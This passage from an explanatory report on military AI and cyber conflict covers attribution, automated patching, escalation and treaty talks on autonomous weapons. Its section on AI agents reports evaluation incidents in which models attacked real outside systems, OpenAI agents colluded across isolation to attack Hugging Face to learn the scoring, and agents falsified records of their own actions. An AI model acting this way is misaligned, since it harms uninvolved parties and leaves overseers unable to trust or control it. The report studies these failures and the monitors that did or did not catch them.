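To find the intruder, investigators need the hospital's logs, which may lead to another hijacked machine in a fourth country. They must eventually connect a machine to a person, and that person to a government. This can take days, months or years. If they have an independent 90% chance of getting each of four such links right, their chance of naming the right government is only about 66%. An attacker can lower those odds by choosing a route that implicates someone else. For example, a group that wanted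 two states to fight could attack one through the other's military hospital.

The think tank interface proposes that defenders treat a foreign system as critical infrastructure if it would count as such in their own country. Software could apply that rule to a hospital only if it had data linking the hospital to its network address. Attackers also use shared cloud computers, and disabling one may cut off customers who have no connection with the attack.

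Blocking the address gives people time to call the hospital, so striking back at once usually gains little. The case for a fast counterattack is stronger when blocking does not work, such as when a flood of traffic fills the power company's connection. But such floods often come from thousands of hijacked home and office devices, so an automatic counterattack could hit their innocent owners.

### The pace of attack and repair

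AI is shortening the time defenders have to respond. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, Smith (2025) reported. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, which makes software for building websites, issued an emergency patch for a security flaw. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the warning. WordPress forced the update onto affected sites automatically rather than wait for administrators to install it, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

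DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task.

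A patch written in 45 minutes would beat attackers who need 90, provided it works and reaches users in time. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave the planted flaws to two other AI agents for comparison, then had experts review the patches that passed every automatic check. Of those patches, the experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying fault, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours. These were not the finalists' patches, and newer models would probably make fewer such errors. But a defence that installed patches as soon as they passed the automatic checks would have installed all the faulty ones.

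Repair was much slower in the October 2026 emergency over PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team worked out several fixes but struggled for months to choose one, because each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, whose researchers used AI, reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault.

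The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after those reports and a day after news of the flaws leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that many operators took their websites offline as a precaution, so the threat alone interrupted services.

The immediate damage was smaller than many had feared. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes this to the plan to give large web hosts the fix before its public release and to the flaws being hard to exploit. But many servers remained unpatched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that in November PHP fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October repair had only partly fixed.

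The PHP team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Human involvement did not guarantee a complete repair, even after ten weeks. AI seems to have sped up finding flaws far more than choosing safe fixes, so defenders may face growing pressure to automate that choice as well.

### AI agents that attacked real systems

Software with permission to act in other networks would have to tell whether a system is real and whether it is a legitimate target. AI agents have failed to do this during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the first three.

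In each exercise, the model was asked to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. It now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that they pursued the task recklessly.

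The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record, adding stronger signs that the setting was real, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. The evidence was therefore recognisable, but the model had discounted it during the task.

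Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake closer to the hospital case when its fictional target shared a name with a real company. The model identified the company as real in its reasoning, but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable over the network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

A third model, which Anthropic had not released, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it recognised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. In 1979 NORAD's screens showed a simulated attack as real, and officers found the error by checking other sensors. These models instead mistook real systems for simulated ones, and checking did not reliably correct the error.

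OpenAI's agents went wrong in another way when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, so being better able to tell what was real would not have stopped them.

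METR found that agents had falsified some of the results of their own actions in about 7% of the records it examined. The examples were small, but they suggest that armed forces could be misled if they rely on such records to establish what their software did.

These incidents do not show how often a defensive product would attack an uninvolved party, because the agents were told to break into systems and the Claude models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released versions. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. But a military cyber unit would also tell its agents to break into systems, and it might remove safeguards that made them refuse.

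In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. This time they were right, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger. The result also shows how hard these agents are to test, because a safe test has to be a simulation.

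One of the monitors Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that blocked harmful actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. Physically separating the test systems from the internet would have been safer still, because that limit does not depend on the agent's judgment. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the systems had been cut off.

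### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to military retaliation

So far, governments have generally absorbed cyberattacks without using force. If they continue to, an automatic counterattack on the wrong party would be less dangerous. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists*, counted 110 cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. The incidents involved only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most were minor.

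In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) also found that Americans they surveyed were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against attacks that did similar damage by other means. Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed war games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016 and found that the players, many of them experienced officials, seldom answered cyberattacks with military force.

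Governments may even use cyberattacks to avoid stronger measures. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk drone in June 2019 and President Trump called off an air strike, American officials told reporters that US forces had attacked Iranian computer systems instead, and no war followed. One exception to this restraint came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for cyberattacks, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

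Several explanations fit this record, and automation affects them differently. Most cyberattacks have done limited damage, and many automated ones would too. Governments can often keep an attack secret, so leaders can ignore it without seeming weak. Slow attribution also gives leaders time to calm down. Software that retaliated within seconds would remove both that delay and the option of ignoring the attack.

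The findings therefore apply best to the decision to use military force, as long as people still make it. They provide little evidence about exchanges between programs, which could escalate through the feedback described earlier if each reply were stronger than the last. Such an exchange might disable many computers without leading to missile strikes, because leaders would still have to decide whether to launch them.

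A large increase in attacks would also make the past a weaker guide. Even if none of the 110 incidents had drawn military retaliation, and all were independent, the true rate of retaliation could be as high as 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 incidents would lead to about 27 military responses. The true rate may be far lower, but 110 incidents are too few to show it.

Fear of cyberattack could encourage states to automate their nuclear forces, where automation is most dangerous. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game with 580 players in which some teams learned that their nuclear command networks might be vulnerable. This gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged some to automate their nuclear forces or give commanders advance permission to fire.

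An automatic counterattack could hit a computer that passes on missile warnings as easily as a hospital's server. If that happened during a crisis, the government that lost the computer might take the loss as preparation for a nuclear strike and have only minutes to decide how to respond. Most leaders who have shown restraint after an attack had days to think, and the attack threatened much less.

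## Limits that states have adopted, proposed or refused

Since 2012, governments have set out limits on military AI in directives, bills, resolutions and joint statements. Most are promises that a government could reinterpret or withdraw on its own, and few give its rivals a way to check whether it is keeping them.

Restraint is hard to sustain when nobody can check it, because each side may fear being the only one to practise it. The United States and China declined to sign a 2026 declaration on military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. In the article, Ruben Brekelmans, speaking as Dutch defence minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". In this game-theory problem, both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

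Detection can change the calculation. Suppose a state gains g by secretly breaking a limit and loses L if its rivals find out and abandon the limit too. If the chance that they find out is d, cheating pays when (1 − d) × g is greater than d × L, which means when

d < g / (g + L)

If a state gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught (both figures are invented), it benefits on average from cheating unless rivals have at least a 60% chance of detecting it. Satellites might well give rivals that chance of detecting a new missile base. But a software update can let a drone attack without the pilot approval it used to need, and the drone looks the same from outside. The practical test for any limit on automation is therefore whether a rival government or an international inspector could tell if an armed force was obeying it.

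### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 is one of the most detailed policies on autonomous weapons that any military power has published. It requires appropriate levels of human judgment, and developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

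The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior reviews. It also exempts supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. It does not cover cyber weapons, so it would not apply to software that struck back at a hijacked hospital server. It also does not treat targeting software such as Maven as a weapon.

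The directive is public, but the Pentagon conducts the reviews internally. A law passed in 2024 requires it to report to Congress each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, which gives American legislators some means of checking. Russian and Chinese officers would have to rely on the Pentagon's own statements.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. That deadline passed on 3 September. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays the Washington Post. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*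 (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach.

The Pentagon appears to be losing interest in the standard. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon AI memo of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. A strategy memo does not repeal a directive, and the new version may keep the phrase. But the secretary of defense could drop it without asking Congress or any ally, which is the main weakness of a limit that exists only as policy.

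### The Senate's attempt to write it into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to remedy this weakness in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the existing reviews into law and spell out what human judgment requires. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in its operation or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to send its controllers enough data to monitor it. Republicans accepted this language, which came largely from senior Democrats. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

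Two of the requirements would produce evidence that is now missing. The first is a record of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A force could easily keep this record for a weapon that follows written rules, like Patriot. For a neural network, it could log the inputs and the score, but not logic that an investigator could read. The second is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units reported honestly, analysts could compare the number of errors that crews caught with the number that killed someone. Units might not do so if their commanders expected blame.

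The committee would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work against an adaptive enemy. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If both measures took effect, the requirement for thorough tests could easily be met only on paper.

The committee draft is not binding, and provisions like these can be dropped when the House and Senate negotiate a final bill. The committee also recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a similar one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

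The Pentagon plans to nominate a commander for its Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo states that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. So at the end of November the Pentagon was still preparing for Congress to leave the command out of the law. The memo's mission statement mentions rapidly building cheap uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange", but not human judgment. The memo is only a page long, so this is weak evidence of what the command will do. But whoever writes doctrine for these weapons will decide how much their operators trust them, as the Army did with Patriot.

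### A supplier's limits on its own models

A company can also try to set limits. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He also argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not yet been updated to address this.

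The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Officials said they had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, but that the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations. The Pentagon's position has a democratic argument in its favor, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic's position has one too, since Congress has passed no law against fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" could include them.

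When the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have since split on whether such designations are lawful. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes the ruling as striking down the Pentagon's "blacklisting". On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

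The two courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier and did not have to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. The appeals court's reasoning also bears on verification. A company that can see how a customer uses its model, or train the model to refuse, could enforce a limit far better than a foreign inspector. But an army has good reason to fear that the same ability might let the company interrupt an operation.

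The White House has since ordered agencies, in its June memorandum, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Even without that order, a limit set by one company would bind the government only until a competitor offered a similar model without it. Legislation could protect Americans from surveillance more durably, but the Senate committee's text is less specific about surveillance than the rival bills that several Democrats proposed.

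### Promises about nuclear launch

States have found it easiest to agree on limits for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", the first time their two governments had said this together. The one-sentence statement defined no terms and created no obligation under international law.

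A year later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to approve a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The same committee passed a broader resolution on military AI by 166 to 5. The United States and Russia opposed both, although neither would have been binding. The 44 abstentions on the nuclear resolution suggest that agreement is weaker once a text goes beyond the launch decision. At UN discussions in Geneva in 2026, many participants insisted that people must make decisions about nuclear use (Arms Control Association, 2026), but they reached no consensus on measures.

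The Senate committee's draft would go further than a statement and prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

All these texts concern the final decision. None would prevent states from using software to assess whether a warning was real, estimate how many missiles were coming or list the available responses. If a president had six minutes to decide and saw one recommendation on a screen, that would still count as human control under the Biden–Xi statement.

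Nuclear command networks are among the best-kept secrets of any state, so no outsider could check whether a person controlled a launch. The inability to check may matter less than it would for drones. Leaders generally want to keep the launch decision for themselves, as Horowitz argued, so they would gain little by breaking a promise to keep humans in control. If the gain from cheating (g) is 2 and the loss from being caught (L) is 50, even a 4% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. The promise is least dependable when a government fears losing its leaders or weapons in a first strike, because it would gain a lot from automation.

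A limit on hardware would be easier to monitor than a limit on the use of software. Satellites could look for the special submarines that carry Russia's uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, for example, but they could not show how much officers at a launch centre rely on software.

### The text agreed in September 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the parties to finish drafting the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists miscalculation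 and escalation among the concerns.

The expert group that drafted the text met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 states had reached consensus. At a preparatory meeting a week later, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text covers the definition of lethal autonomous weapons, the rules of war that apply to them, the human role, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility.

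The definition was a gain for those who want strict rules. The ICRC (2026) had urged states in August not to weaken it. A United Nations transcript of the last day's talks records In den Bosch saying that the definition depends on what a system can do. The experts had considered defining these weapons by their purpose or main function and decided against it. A definition based on capability also helps with verification, because an inspector could in principle test what a captured or exported weapon can do, but would have to take a government's word for what it was meant to do.

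In den Bosch also explained that the definition excludes a weapon if people have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but includes one that chooses among a whole class of targets. This is very close to the Pentagon's distinction between a given column of tanks and any tank of the same model.

The wording on human control became weaker, or at least vaguer. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates referred to the wording of the later September version as "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. In the later order, "human" clearly describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that limits built into the software count as control.

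Governments soon gave the phrase different meanings. On the last day of the talks, Türkiye said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control. At the preparatory meeting the following week, Italy said people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". France read the text as reaffirming that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, while Russia wanted each state to decide on the form and method. An army that let a weapon search a large area for targets for a day could probably claim to satisfy several of these readings.

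IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that, on the last day of talks, American and Russian diplomats forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Tan's dispatch, based on the same report, adds that the two delegations also removed requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. They made these changes in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and outside observers gone. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

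The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents. Public statements from the following week support its account in part. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgment. France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. An earlier draft had allowed only a human to change a weapon's targets and mission.

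The lack of a rule requiring human review of targets matters most for systems already in use. In Gaza, the important variable was how many independent sources an analyst had to consult before approving a name as a target. A review requirement would not have set that number, but it would have given other states a basis for asking what it was.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The September text was only a set of elements. The CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, was to decide whether to turn it into a treaty. Russia held up the proceedings at the start in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold, who supports a treaty, followed the wording of the proposed mandate through the week.

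| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly specifying existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
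| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

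Reports differ on who was to blame. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, blames the collapse on Russian objections. Løvold and Jurist blame both Russia and the United States. A Swissinfo extract in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States "among others". These accounts are compatible if the United States resisted a treaty all week and Russia then refused the last compromise. Løvold reports that Russia's chief delegate claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The final bargaining was private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 a.m. text if Russia had.

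Other states were reluctant too. Türkiye had said in September that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and India wanted to continue deliberating. In a body that works by consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another one blocks it.

Russia argued in September that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI. It saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and expected such weapons to reduce the harm of war. The United States said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings and technical subgroups. In November it preferred voluntary norms. Its point about modified weapons is serious, because retraining can change a network greatly, but the United States had just helped to shorten the text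 on which this detailed work would build.

Supporters of a treaty answer that governments wrote the law of war for human decisions. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some states see a gap in accountability because the law binds states and individuals, not machines. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that over 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish within a year.

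These states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they will now have to. South Africa and South Korea warned against this in September because competing sets of rules could deepen divisions between states. The landmine treaty led most countries to give up the weapon, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. Inspectors checking compliance can also count mines in a warehouse, but they could not count autonomous drones this way if the same aircraft also flew under human control.

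### Records that an inspector could check

Armies will not let foreigners read their software, for the sound military reason that a copy would help an enemy design decoys. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. Any workable inspection therefore has to examine how a force used a weapon without revealing how the weapon works.

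*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggests a way to check whether a person approved an attack. For each attack, the attacking force would store a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would send an international body only a *hash* of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel and that nobody can use to reconstruct the contents. If someone later alleged that no person had approved the attack, inspectors could ask for the record, recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had edited the record since the attack.

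The method would detect changes to a record, but not a record that was false from the beginning. It could show that an officer pressed "approve" after 20 seconds, but not whether the officer had thought about the decision. A force might also leave its worst attacks out of the records. Suppose inspectors learned of 1,000 strikes from satellite images and wreckage, and asked for the records of 50 chosen at random. If the force had no genuine records for 50 of the strikes, the inspectors would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one gap. If it had no genuine records for only 10, their chance would be about 40%. Such checks could expose a general practice of attacking without approval but would miss many isolated cases.

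No armed force has agreed to anything like this. If the Senate committee's rule on records became law, American forces would at least keep much of the necessary data. Congress could use it to examine past strikes, even if no foreign inspector did.

### Ways to slow a crisis

Rival states can lower the risk of escalation through *confidence-building measures*, which make each side's behaviour easier to interpret. They can adopt these measures without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

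The mildest limit is an exchange of information. The United States proposed in September that states voluntarily share how they apply the law of war to these weapons, and India suggested comparing national practice. Governments accept such exchanges readily because they can choose what to reveal. A state could usefully tell its neighbours how its patrol drones respond to a warning shot, but the neighbours could not verify this until someone fired one.

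A hotline gives leaders a quick way to explain an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can help in the hours after a clash between two drone swarms, when each government is trying to work out who started it, but it cannot interrupt the clash while the swarms are exchanging fire every second. It also works only if people are willing to use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately, and India did not publicly admit the accident for two days. Pakistan did not retaliate. In February 2023, after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defense secretary.

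Incident agreements set rules for encounters between militaries. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and the two navies met every year to discuss violations. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such an agreement might require uncrewed boats to keep a minimum distance from foreign ships or to carry a visible mark. Breaches of these rules are relatively easy to verify because the other ship's crew can see them, but states may still disagree about what happened. In 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of pointing its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft, South Korea denied it, and the dispute lasted for years.

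Other states can also observe whether a force obeys limits on where it operates. If two forces keep their armed drones 40 kilometres apart, drones flying at 20 metres per second need about 33 minutes to reach the other side. At one kilometre they need 50 seconds. The longer gap gives officers time to telephone each other and recall the drones. Radar can detect a drone entering the empty zone whether a person or software is steering it. The main obstacle is that states with a disputed border often refuse to agree on where the zone should be.

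Limits on duration can stop an exchange from growing. In the earlier example, replies came every second, each 1.2 times as forceful as the last, and the force in use grew about 56,000-fold in a minute. If each side's permission for automatic fire expired after five replies, the force would grow about sixfold over the ten replies before a person had to decide whether to continue. An opponent could not see this setting in advance, and might try to attack just after the permission expired. An opponent could more easily trust a physical limit, such as a munition carrying fuel for only 20 minutes, because its range and endurance are hard to change with a software update.

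In 1996 India and China agreed to a limit based on location, under which neither side would open fire within two kilometres of their disputed frontier. When their soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in June 2020, they used clubs and stones. India lost 20 men and China acknowledged four deaths, but nobody is known to have fired a gun, and the fighting did not spread. The soldiers kept to the rule even as their comrades died. A patrol drone would follow it only if its designers had programmed the same restriction, and the other side could confirm this only by watching what the drone did.
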